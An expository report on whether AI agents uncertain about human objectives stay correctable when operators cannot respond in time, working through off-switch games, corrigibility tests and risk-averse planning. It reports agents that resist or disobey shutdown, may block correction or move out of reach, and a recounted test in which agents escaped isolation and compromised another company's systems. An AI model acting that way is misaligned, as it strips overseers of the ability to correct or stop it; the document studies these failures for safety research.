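# Whether AI systems uncertain about human objectives remain controllable when operators cannot intervene in real time

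## The proposal and the problem of the absent operator

The problem of controlling a machine that acts before anyone can respond is older than the field of AI safety. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, discussed it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", and concluded that people who use them had better be quite sure of the purpose they put in. More than half a century later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed instead building a machine that is unsure of its purpose, treats human behaviour as evidence about it, and for that reason lets people correct it or switch it off. The usual argument for this proposal assumes that a person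 can respond before the machine acts, which is impossible in the case Wiener described.

Wiener's argument is most obviously about speed. A driver may see a wall and still hit it because the car reaches it before he can brake. Wiener also held that human control depends on feedback, so a person with a working brake still needs information about when to use it. He compared the lack of this information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. In another example, the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water, and he might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's books for the charm to stop it. Control can also fail when nothing moves too fast for a person to follow. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output can bankrupt its owner before he learns that he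 should have stopped production six months earlier.

Two of the texts that set out Russell's proposal quote Wiener's sentence without the clause on speed and irrevocability. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote and which gave the proposal its mathematical form, opens with the sentence but has an ellipsis in place of that clause. Russell's Science Focus article for general readers, *How to make AI that works, for us*, makes the same cut. The shortened quotation is a warning about wrong purposes. That is a fair use of the sentence, but Wiener's full point is that a wrong purpose is most dangerous when nobody can interfere, and that the obstacle to interfering is time.

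### From a fixed objective to an uncertain one

In this report, the agent is the AI system that chooses actions. The operator is the person or group it acts for, who may correct or stop it.

Most AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model, in which designers specify an objective and the agent finds the actions that best achieve it. The objective may be a goal for a search program, a cost function for a controller, or a reward function for a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this model "a mistake", because outside artificial settings such as a game board people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly. For example, if designers reward a vacuum-cleaning robot each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again (an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues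 take from Russell and Norvig's textbook). A capable agent with a wrong objective is also hard to correct. Shutdown would keep it from achieving the objective, so a good plan includes defending itself against shutdown.

In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in a review by AI and Faith, Russell writes that the standard model works only if the objective is sure to be complete and correct, or "if the machinery can easily be reset". He expects neither condition to hold as AI grows more powerful. But operators also cannot reset a distant machine of limited intelligence if its radio link is dead, so a wrong objective is a concern even without superhuman intelligence.

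*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles that Russell's book offers as a replacement for giving AI a fixed objective. The agent's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Objective uncertainty means that the agent holds a probability distribution over what the operator wants and revises it as evidence comes in. Russell counts choices, commands, requests, permissions, inaction, artifacts and social structures as evidence. The formal version is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which agent and operator share one payoff but only the operator knows what it is.

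An agent in this position has reason to defer, that is, to let the operator's decision, or the best available evidence of it, determine what the agent does. If the operator reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the planned action was bad, and an agent whose only aim is to satisfy the operator does better by heeding it. The off-switch game, a small assistance game, formalizes this reasoning.

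The argument depends on the agent receiving further evidence about human preferences. Russell concedes that if nothing can ever resolve the uncertainty, it has no effect on the decision, and the agent may as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as though someone had specified it. His design differs from the standard model because information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it runs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already included a case without that flow, a "deployment phase" in which the robot acts alone on what it learned earlier. Its best policy in that phase is to maximise reward under the average of its beliefs. Whether an absent operator puts an agent in the same position depends on how long the absence lasts, whether the agent can wait, and what other evidence it can get in the meantime.

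### Four causes of a contact gap

A real-time intervention is a correction or stop that arrives before the action it concerns has taken effect. A contact gap is any period when operators cannot intervene in real time. The cause of the gap determines what the operator still knows and what the agent can infer from the operator's silence.

The agent may act faster than people can respond. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, told Diemel (2019) that an autonomous car cannot ask its driver whether to brake because there is no time. Even a driver with a perfect view and a working pedal may be effectively absent at that moment, so the car must already have any guidance it is going to use.

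The situation is different when the operator is far away. Voyager 1 reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (2026), so a radio command takes about 24 hours to arrive and the reply another 24. In *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (Strickland, 2025), project manager Suzanne Dodd gives the example of a greeting sent at 8 a.m. on a Monday, which gets an answer at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The operators see what the craft did a day late, and by the time their response reaches it, the information behind that response is two days old. An agent at that distance would have to judge whether an order still fits the circumstances.

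A link can also fail completely. Voyager 1 lost contact for about two days in October 2026 and then resumed its signal by itself, according to The Insider's *«Вояджер-1» удалился от Земли на расстояние в один световой день* (2026). While a link is down, a lack of objection is not evidence of approval, so an agent whose model of the operator treated silence as consent would wrongly infer that the operator approved of its actions.

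The remaining cause is overload, where one operator has too many agents to watch. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts an internal OpenAI test of July 2026 in which some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the intrusion when it ended it, and another four days passed before OpenAI found that the agents were its own. Overload was not the only problem, because the agents were also evading controls, but a supervisor probably could not have read that many messages as they were sent. An overloaded operator may leave an agent's question unread even when every channel is open. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore treats the allocation of limited human oversight as a separate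 problem from working out what people want.

The causes can combine, as when one person supervises many fast agents over a poor connection. The length of a gap is a poor measure of its danger, which also depends on whether the agent's actions are "irrevocable", the other half of Wiener's phrase. Two days without contact do little harm if the operator can undo whatever the agent did. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents, and that an effective override may be impossible for consequential, irreversible actions.

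### What "controllable" means

Control can mean more than obeying commands. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" to distinguish four types of control. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and pulls in at the first rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for a command, because its model of the passenger predicts that they would benefit from a workout.

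The car under explicit control is perfectly obedient and may get its passenger killed. A second defect of obedience is that it extends to malicious instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to people with legitimate authority over them, from submissive agents, which follow any instruction. The European Union's AI Act addresses part of the difficulty by requiring that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", although Perez observes that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

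If the passenger cannot speak, explicit and implicit control have no command to carry out, which leaves only the two types that rely on the car's own model of the passenger. Under aligned control, the car uses that model to interpret a decision the passenger has made, whereas under delegated control it uses the model to decide for the passenger. An agent in a contact gap has no new decision to interpret, so it drifts towards delegated control whether or not anyone intended that. The operator keeps control only if the agent defers to the operator over its own guess once contact resumes.

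Yampolskiy himself doubts that any arrangement will do. People in control may give unsafe orders, and a machine in control leaves people subject to its choices, so he concludes that neither option provides both control and safety. He deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and grants that a simple program for tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. Most of the agents that people now leave unattended fall somewhere in between, and for them the useful question is which parts of control survive a gap. An agent is controllable in this sense if it passes three separate tests:

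1. Conduct: during the gap, the agent does what the operator would accept.
2. Non-obstruction: the agent does nothing to block later correction.
3. Recovery: correction works once contact returns.

Passing one does not guarantee passing the others. Much depends on the default action, which is what the agent does when it is unsure and gets no answer, such as stopping, holding position or carrying on. A car that halts wherever it loses its link does not obstruct its operator and will restart on command, but it fails on conduct if it halts in the fast lane. A trading program might make only trades that its owner would have approved, but also change the password that lets the owner in. Recovery can fail even when the agent cooperates because, as Perez points out, stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

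Non-obstruction is the core of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resistance or manipulation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, also wanted agents that do not deceive, that preserve safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and that tend to repair them if they break. The repair requirement applies to contact gaps, because a dead link is a broken safety measure that a corrigible agent should try to restore. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower version, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and does not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replaces the button with a shutdown request of any kind and ties the required behaviour to particular circumstances, since these may call for different shutdown behaviour,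 as with the car on the highway.

A list by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, summarised in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), comes closer to the three tests. It requires an agent to shut down on request, keep the human informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial, and do no harm by shutting down. The agent cannot keep the operator informed while they are out of contact, but it can keep an accurate record for the operator to read afterwards. Without that record, the returning operator would resemble Wiener's case of ataxia, able to act but unable to tell what needs correcting.

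Theory, experiments and field records each provide limited evidence on these tests. *The Veto Variable* (2026) names two assumptions behind theorems about deference: the agent's uncertainty must be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right, and it must model the operator's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of the objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the agent must already be trying to serve the human's interests, which is itself an open problem. No theorem can establish that a given machine meets these conditions. In experiments, researchers set the true objective, so they can measure directly how far the agent falls short of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this with 500 randomly drawn objectives in a small grid world, but their human was also a program and behaved as specified. Field records contain real delays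 and real people. Perez examined some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, coded independently by two language models, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for it. A collection of harms leaves out the gaps in which nothing went wrong, so it cannot give a failure rate. And since almost all current systems follow the standard model, by Russell's account, such records are better evidence about contact gaps than about objective uncertainty.

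## Why uncertainty leads an agent to wait, and what happens when no answer comes

The formal case for deference rests on a game in which each player decides once. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that could disable its off switch would leave it working. The answer depends on how unsure the agent is about what the operator wants, and on how closely the operator's decisions match those wants. The game assumes that the operator always replies in time and that the reply carries no penalty. Simple arithmetic shows how the result changes without these two assumptions.

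### The game and its payoffs

The agent is considering one action, which has value U to the operator. The operator knows U but cannot write their preferences down in full, so the agent has only a probability distribution over U. The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the operator, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which gives a payoff of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the operator to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent and the operator receive the same payoff.

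| Agent's move | If the operator would switch it off | If the operator would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ (delta) for the agent's incentive to wait. It is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E stands for an average over the agent's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the operator permits an action of value U.

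As an invented example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational operator permits the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The advantage of waiting over acting at once, Δ, is therefore 4, which equals the expected loss that the operator's veto prevents.

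Theorem 1 generalises the example. If the operator is rational, Δ is never negative, whatever the agent believes, and it is strictly positive as long as the agent gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The operator's decision to permit or veto the action is evidence of whether it is good, so the agent does well to follow either answer. Even a highly confident agent would prefer to wait, although Δ would shrink to 0.2 if the chance of −20 were only 1 per cent.

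For a rational operator, Δ is the smaller of two amounts: the expected loss that a veto prevents and the expected gain that permission allows. In the example these are 4 and 8, so Δ is 4. An agent inclined to act benefits mainly from the operator's ability to veto, while one inclined to stay off benefits mainly from the operator's ability to give permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for normally distributed beliefs. It grows as the distribution widens and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero.

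The theorem closely parallels an older result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of the best decision. An answer lets the agent choose separately for the good case and the bad case instead of choosing one option for both. The operator's decision reveals only whether U is positive or negative, which is all the agent needs to know to choose between acting and stopping. Δ is the value of the operator's information, and in the example an agent would give up any amount of expected utility below 4 to get it.

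Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to wait only if the operator's decision depends on U, the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the operator with a bolt of lightning that disables the agent at random. If the operator permits the action with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The agent then has no reason to wait, even though the off switch works.

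Corollary 1 concerns an agent that is certain of U. If the agent is sure that the action is worth 4, waiting for a rational operator is also worth 4, so it is indifferent. If it thinks the operator would wrongly block the action 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 3.6, so it acts at once. An agent that is certain of U therefore defers only to an operator it believes is infallible, and even then it has no positive reason to do so. The corollary assumes that the agent and the operator have the same knowledge of the world. An agent that knew the operator's preferences exactly could still need an off switch if the operator knew a fact that made the plan disastrous.

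### Operators who make mistakes

Operators make mistakes, and an agent that has little doubt about what to do has little reason to defer to a poor judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond to one.

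They model a milder kind of fallibility, in which the operator errs at random but seldom when much is at stake. The probability of permission is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy the operator is. At β = 0 the operator is rational, and as β grows the operator approaches a coin toss. In the worked example, an operator with β = 10 permits the good action about 73 per cent of the time and lets the bad one through about 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, still more than the 4 from acting at once. At β = 20 those rates are 62 and 27 per cent, waiting is worth about 3.9, and the agent acts without asking.

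Theorem 2 splits the incentive into two parts for an agent whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

π′ is the rate at which permission becomes more likely as the action gets better, so E[π′] measures how responsive the operator is to the action's quality. C is the event that the operator overrules the agent's best guess. The second part is what the agent would lose if those interventions were random. The agent prefers waiting only if the operator's responsiveness multiplied by the agent's uncertainty exceeds that loss.

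The formula also covers an absent operator, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not use it that way. If the operator never answers, π is constant, so E[π′] is zero and the uncertainty term vanishes, however large σ² is. For an agent that leans towards acting, Δ is −μ if silence means "stop", because the agent is always overruled, and zero if silence means "go ahead". An absent operator is therefore a less useful judge than a noisy but attentive one.

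Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal distributions and about the shape of the operator's errors. They represent a fallible operator as a rational player whose preferences chance sometimes reverses, which lets them treat any pattern of mistakes with ordinary game theory. They found that five numbers settle the agent's choice:

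- the probability that the action is good;
- its average value if it is good;
- its average value if it is bad;
- the probability that the operator judges correctly when it is good;
- the probability that the operator judges correctly when it is bad.

The value of waiting is the expected gain from good actions the operator permits, minus the expected loss from bad actions the operator fails to stop.

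In the worked example, if the operator errs with probability ε in either direction, waiting is worth 8 − 12ε, so the agent defers as long as the error rate is below one in three. If the operator errs only by blocking good actions, the agent defers at error rates up to one half. If the operator errs only by missing bad actions, waiting beats acting as long as the operator catches some of them, because in every other case the agent does what it would have done anyway.

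Wängberg and colleagues note that people can make wrong decisions because they cannot process data fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading. The model can therefore treat a slow operator as an unreliable one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also supports the emphasis on uncertainty: with a boundedly rational operator, an agent leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the players hold private information, even a perfectly rational operator may not be enough to make the agent defer.

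### Removing the operator by degrees

None of these versions of the game includes the possibility that an answer fails to arrive. The following extension is the author's own and not a published result. The action is the same and the operator is rational, but the operator's answer arrives in time only with probability q, and waiting reduces the payoff by c whether or not an answer comes. We also assume that q does not depend on whether the action is good, as when a radio link fails for unrelated reasons.

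The agent now needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes. It could stay off unless it hears otherwise, or it could decide for itself. In this example it would decide to act, because acting is worth 4 on average and staying off is worth 0.

| Rule after silence | Value of waiting | Waiting beats acting at once if | Chance of an answer needed when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay off | 8q − c | 8q − c > 4 | more than 62.5% |
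| Agent decides for itself | 8q + 4(1 − q) − c | 4q > c | more than 25% |

If the agent decides for itself when no answer comes, it waits only if q × Δ, the earlier incentive to wait multiplied by the chance of getting an answer, exceeds c. The condition is harder to meet under the stay-off rule because, without an answer, the agent also loses every good action it would otherwise have carried out. Even if c is zero, the agent then waits only if an answer is more likely than not.

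Requiring an agent to stay off after silence can increase risk, because the rule binds only an agent that waits and makes waiting less attractive. Suppose q = 0.4 and the loss from delay is negligible. Under the stay-off rule, waiting is worth 3.2 and acting at once is worth 4, so an agent that can bypass the operator acts at once and runs the full 20 per cent risk of the bad outcome. If the agent may decide for itself after silence, waiting is worth 5.6, so it waits. The operator then catches 40 per cent of the bad cases, and the risk falls to 12 per cent. The stay-off rule reduces the risk to zero only if something other than the agent's own calculation enforces it. In this example, enforcement would sacrifice fairly little expected value, the difference between 4 and 3.2.

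When q = 0, the agent acts whatever the rule for silence is, and accepts the 20 per cent chance of −20.

The causes of a contact gap affect q and c differently. For a car that has to brake now, q is close to zero. For a distant spacecraft, an answer may be almost certain to come, but c includes two days of lost opportunity and any harm from the delay. When operators are overloaded, q falls as unread questions pile up. If the link is dead, the agent may also not know q.

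An agent that does not know its link to the operators is dead can become overconfident if it treats silence as evidence. Suppose operators speak up only to object, and the agent initially puts the probability that an action is bad at 20 per cent. If it believes that half of all objections get through, silence lowers that probability to about 11 per cent. If it believes that 90 per cent get through, silence lowers it to about 2 per cent. But no objection can get through a dead link, so the probability should stay at 20 per cent.

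The published quantity most similar to c is in Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), which relaxes the original game's assumptions that it lasts one round, that the operator is rational and that feedback carries no penalty. Each proposal takes the operator's time and attention, and the agent stands idle while it waits. If an agent asks before every step of a long task, the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps. A household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug and rinse each plate would be practically useless. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking, even when the operator is in the room.

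One obvious remedy is for the agent to ask less often, about whole plans rather than single actions. Freedman and Gleave point out that people judge long, conditional plans less accurately than single actions, and an agent that knows this has less reason to defer to their judgment. Having a person approve a plan before a gap in contact therefore reduces the number of questions but makes the person's answer more likely to be wrong.

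The presence of other agents can also make waiting less worthwhile. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study whether agents still defer when several of them interact. If each of two rivals expects the other to act without consulting anyone, waiting puts each at a disadvantage, and both may go ahead even if each would defer when alone.

### Uncertainty without information

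Russell concedes that if nothing can resolve the agent's uncertainty, it may as well pursue the average objective, and the case q = 0 is an instance of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general result near the start of their paper for Markov decision processes, the standard models of an agent taking a series of actions, each of which affects the state of the world and earns a reward.

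Since the agent never observes anything that bears on the reward function, any plan it follows leads to the same states with the same probabilities whichever reward function is correct. The plan's value under each candidate is a sum of rewards over those states, and averaging these sums across the candidates gives the same result as summing the average rewards. The uncertain agent therefore scores every plan the same as an agent certain of the average objective would, and both choose the same plan. The argument does not cover a plan such as "stop if the operator objects", because what the agent does under it depends on what the operator wants. Such a plan has an effect only if the agent has contact with the operator.

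Suppose an agent can take one of three actions. The first is certain to be worth 4, the second is the familiar gamble between +10 and −20, and the third is worth +1,008 or −1,000 with equal probability. All three average 4, so an agent with no prospect of an answer is indifferent between them. If a rational operator can answer, the incentive to wait is 0 for the first action, 4 for the second and 500 for the third. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it no reason to avoid the most dangerous action when it cannot ask, even though that is the action it has the strongest reason to ask about.

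Such an agent still takes danger into account, because the average includes the bad outcomes. If the loss in the worked example were 50 instead of 20, acting would be worth −2 and the agent would stay off. An agent that was certain the action was worth −2 would also stay off, so the restraint comes from the size and probability of the losses that the designers put into the agent's beliefs, rather than from uncertainty itself. An outcome that the designers left out has no effect on the agent's decision.

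Designers therefore cannot make an agent cautious while the operator is unavailable just by making it less certain about what the operator wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that, even with an operator present, agents more uncertain than the evidence warranted were less valuable to the operator, although they had a stronger incentive to wait. The value peaked when the agent's uncertainty matched the correct statistical estimate, and the loss was worse for agents with more actions to choose from. When the operator is absent, widening the distribution around the same average does not make the agent more cautious. Risk-averse planning avoids this problem because it looks for actions that do acceptably under most plausible objectives instead of choosing the action with the best average.

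While the operator is absent, an observer could not tell an agent that is uncertain about its objective from one that is certain the objective is the average of the possibilities. The difference would appear when the operator returned, because only the uncertain agent would have a reason to treat a correction as new information about the objective. In terms of the three tests of control, uncertainty contributes nothing to conduct if the silence is permanent, but it still contributes to recovery if the silence is temporary. Expecting the operator to return can also change what the agent does in the meantime.

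### Why later contact restores some caution

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses an assistance game in which the operator says nothing for a while and then reveals the entire objective. The agent cannot learn anything about the objective until it is revealed, and then pursues it. The open question is how the agent should behave before then.

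The agent has been compared to an Uber driver with no passenger. The driver does not know where the next customer will want to go, but can wait within easy reach of many likely customers. A restaurant that stocks its kitchen before anyone has ordered is in a similar position. Neither should commit everything to the most likely request.

Their main theorem divides the value of the agent's behaviour into two parts. The first is the reward it collects before the objective is revealed, measured by the average objective. The second is its ability to achieve whatever the objective turns out to be, starting from the state it is in at the time of the revelation. Turner and colleagues call this ability POWER, which is roughly the best value the agent could reach from a state, averaged over all the objectives it considers possible. An agent that permanently gives up options may do well on the first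 part and badly on the second.

As the expected date of the revelation approaches infinity, the second part disappears and the theorem reduces to the earlier result, that the agent can do no better than maximise the average objective. If instead the average objective is the same in every state, the agent should focus only on keeping its options open.

A second theorem covers an operator who has the same probability p of making contact at every step. The agent can then behave optimally by following a fixed reward for each state s:

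R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V\*(s)]

V\*(s) is the most the agent could achieve from that state once it knew the objective. The agent must also discount the future more heavily, by an extra factor of 1 − p per step. p therefore measures how much the prospect of contact influences the agent's behaviour now. This formulation also makes the problem much easier to compute, because planning with a known reward is tractable, while planning under hidden information generally isn't.

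The worked example, again the author's own extension, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent can act at any step but can never undo the action. The operator is out of contact and returns with probability p at each step, and each step of delay reduces the value of every payoff by 5 per cent. Acting now is worth 4, and waiting for the operator to return is worth 8, less the discount for delay. Waiting is worth about 5.2 if p is 10 per cent, so the agent waits, but only about 2.2 if p is 2 per cent, so the agent acts. The break-even point is a little over 5 per cent, or an average wait of 19 steps. The agent therefore sometimes waits even though no answer is available when it makes its choice.

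The agent's reason to wait depends on irreversibility. If it could undo both the action and its harm without any loss, it would have no reason to hold back, because it could act at once and let the operator reverse the action later. Expecting contact gives an agent a reason to avoid permanent mistakes, but much less reason to avoid harm that is complete before anyone returns and leaves later options untouched.

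With a constant p, an agent that starts by waiting will keep waiting, because the future looks the same after every silent step. But if the agent suspects that its link is dead, each silent step makes permanent silence seem more likely. Suppose it begins 90 per cent sure that the link works, and expects a 10 per cent chance of contact at each step if it does and no contact if it doesn't. After 20 silent steps, its confidence in the link has fallen to about 52 per cent, the chance of contact at the next step has dropped just below the break-even point, and the agent acts. An agent that waits because it expects contact therefore becomes less willing to wait during a long gap, even if the operator is about to return.

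Turner and colleagues also tested whether keeping options open helps when correction comes late. In two small grid worlds, they trained one agent to maximise the reward it was given, and another with an added penalty for changing its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. They switched both agents to the true objective at step 10 of 20, and repeated the comparison for 1,000 randomly drawn objectives. In the world where an agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, the penalised agent did better for 78 per cent of the objectives. In the world where the hazard was bumping into a moving person, it did better for only 49 per cent, though its average score was slightly higher. The results may differ because pushing the crate into a corner can't be undone, but Turner and colleagues say they are unsure of the reason.

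An agent that expects to hear from its operator again may also have a reason to resist shutdown. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The agent proposes the bad action, and the operator tells it to switch off. If the game had only one round, the agent would gain nothing by disobeying. With 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on, doing nothing this round, and proposing the other action in the next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. An order to switch off then means that no remaining action is worth taking, so the agent has no reason to resist it. The fix depends on the operator being able to choose correctly between "wait" and "switch off" and to get that answer to the agent.

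Turner and colleagues warn that, under their own criterion, an agent that values its ability to achieve things may prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective, or may travel so far that they can no longer easily reach it. Neither problem can arise in their model, because the agent's actions do not affect when correction happens. Outside the model, an agent may be able to hasten, delay or prevent correction.

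## Methods for acting cautiously without an answer

An agent that maximises the average over its possible objectives will take the +10/−20 gamble when it cannot expect an answer. If the operator would prefer that it hold back, the designers must build in that caution before contact is lost. They can change how the agent interprets its instructions, how heavily it weighs bad outcomes, how much it may alter its surroundings, or whose judgement it tries to reproduce. Each method gives the agent a fallback for when it is in doubt, and protects the operator only if that fallback is safe.

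### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Designers write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward function leaves out lava because she never expected the robot to meet any, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through it. A robot using inverse reward design instead treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, and infers which true objectives could have led a competent designer to write that function for the environment she had in mind.

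The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let s be the weights Alice wrote, w the weights she really wants, and M the environment she had in mind. Let φ(s) be the average features of the routes that the robot would take in M if it followed s. Then

P(s | w, M) ∝ exp(b · w·φ(s))

Alice is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour in M by her own true standards, and b measures how reliable a designer the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about what she wants:

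P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(b · w·φ(s)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's prior belief, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) keeps the robot from favouring objectives under which every route scores well. Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible s, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling possible weights or by treating Alice's function as a set of demonstrations of good driving in M.

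The formula explains why the robot becomes unsure about lava in particular. M contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever Alice writes. The true lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava stays at the prior, whatever number Alice's function gives lava. The robot still learns a good deal from her numbers for dirt and grass.

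This uncertainty would make no difference to a robot that planned for the average score. In the second step, the robot therefore plans to avoid risk. It samples several sets of weights from its belief, finds each route's worst score under any of them, and chooses the route whose worst score is highest. It can look for the worst case once for the whole route or separately at each step. The stepwise version proved more robust, probably because the sample then needs to include only one pessimistic set of weights for each kind of terrain, rather than a single set that is pessimistic about all of them.

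Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava, compared with a robot that took Alice's rewards literally, in four conditions:

- The robot had an indicator for every terrain, including lava.
- Two sensors agreed on the design maps but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other.
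- The robot had no indicator for lava. It saw each cell as 50 noisy numbers, and Alice fitted her rewards to those numbers from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain.
- The robot saw the same numbers, but Alice first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then attached rewards to the labels.

Inverse reward design reliably kept the robot out of lava in the first two conditions and did about as well in the third. The fourth was much harder for every method, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target before the robot evaluated it. However, all the unfamiliar terrain in Lavaland was dangerous, so a robot that avoided everything new would have scored perfectly. The experiment could not measure the benefits such a robot would miss, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of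 gold.

The method suits periods without contact because it needs nothing from the operator once the design is finished. But it does need an accurate record of the situations the designer considered and a set of candidate objectives that includes something close to the true one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the method also assumes the stated objective is correct in the environment it was written for. If Alice's rewards already produce harm on a map without lava, the robot will treat that harm as part of what she wants.

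*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method to agents that keep meeting new features after deployment. The agent stores the environments it encounters until it has a batch. The operator then compares candidate reward functions in each environment, and the agent updates its beliefs. Between updates, the agent plans for the worst sampled reward, or for the average minus a multiple of the variance. This would suit an operator who is only sometimes available, because the agent can act cautiously while the operator is away and save its questions for later.

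### Planning for the worst plausible case

The +10/−20 gamble has a standard deviation of 12. If an agent subtracts k standard deviations from the mean, the gamble scores 4 − 12k and staying off scores 0, so the agent acts only if k is below one third. This rule separates actions that an expected-value agent ranks equally. With k = 0.1, the three actions from the previous section that all average 4 score 4, 2.8 and about −96, so the agent avoids the most dangerous one.

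*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a rule of this kind in a grid world where the agent knows the reward of every tile but one. When the agent planned on the mean, it valued the direct route, through the unknown tile, at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it took the direct route. Subtracting two standard deviations cut the value of the direct route to 2.7, and the agent took the detour. Based on these figures, subtracting only one would probably not have changed its original choice.

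Penalizing standard deviation counts good surprises against an action as much as bad ones. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and +40 with probability 0.2. It cannot do harm, but its standard deviation is also 12, so with k = 2 it scores −8 and the agent refuses it. An agent can avoid this by averaging only over the worst fraction α of cases. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) builds planners that do this for agents that see only part of their surroundings. With α = 1 they plan for the ordinary average, and lower values make them more conservative. They deal with uncertain outcomes rather than unknown objectives, but the same calculation applies. For α above 0.2, the +10/−20 gamble scores 10 − 6/α, so the agent acts only if α is above 0.6.

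*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its most probable world models. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. The agent selects models in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest.

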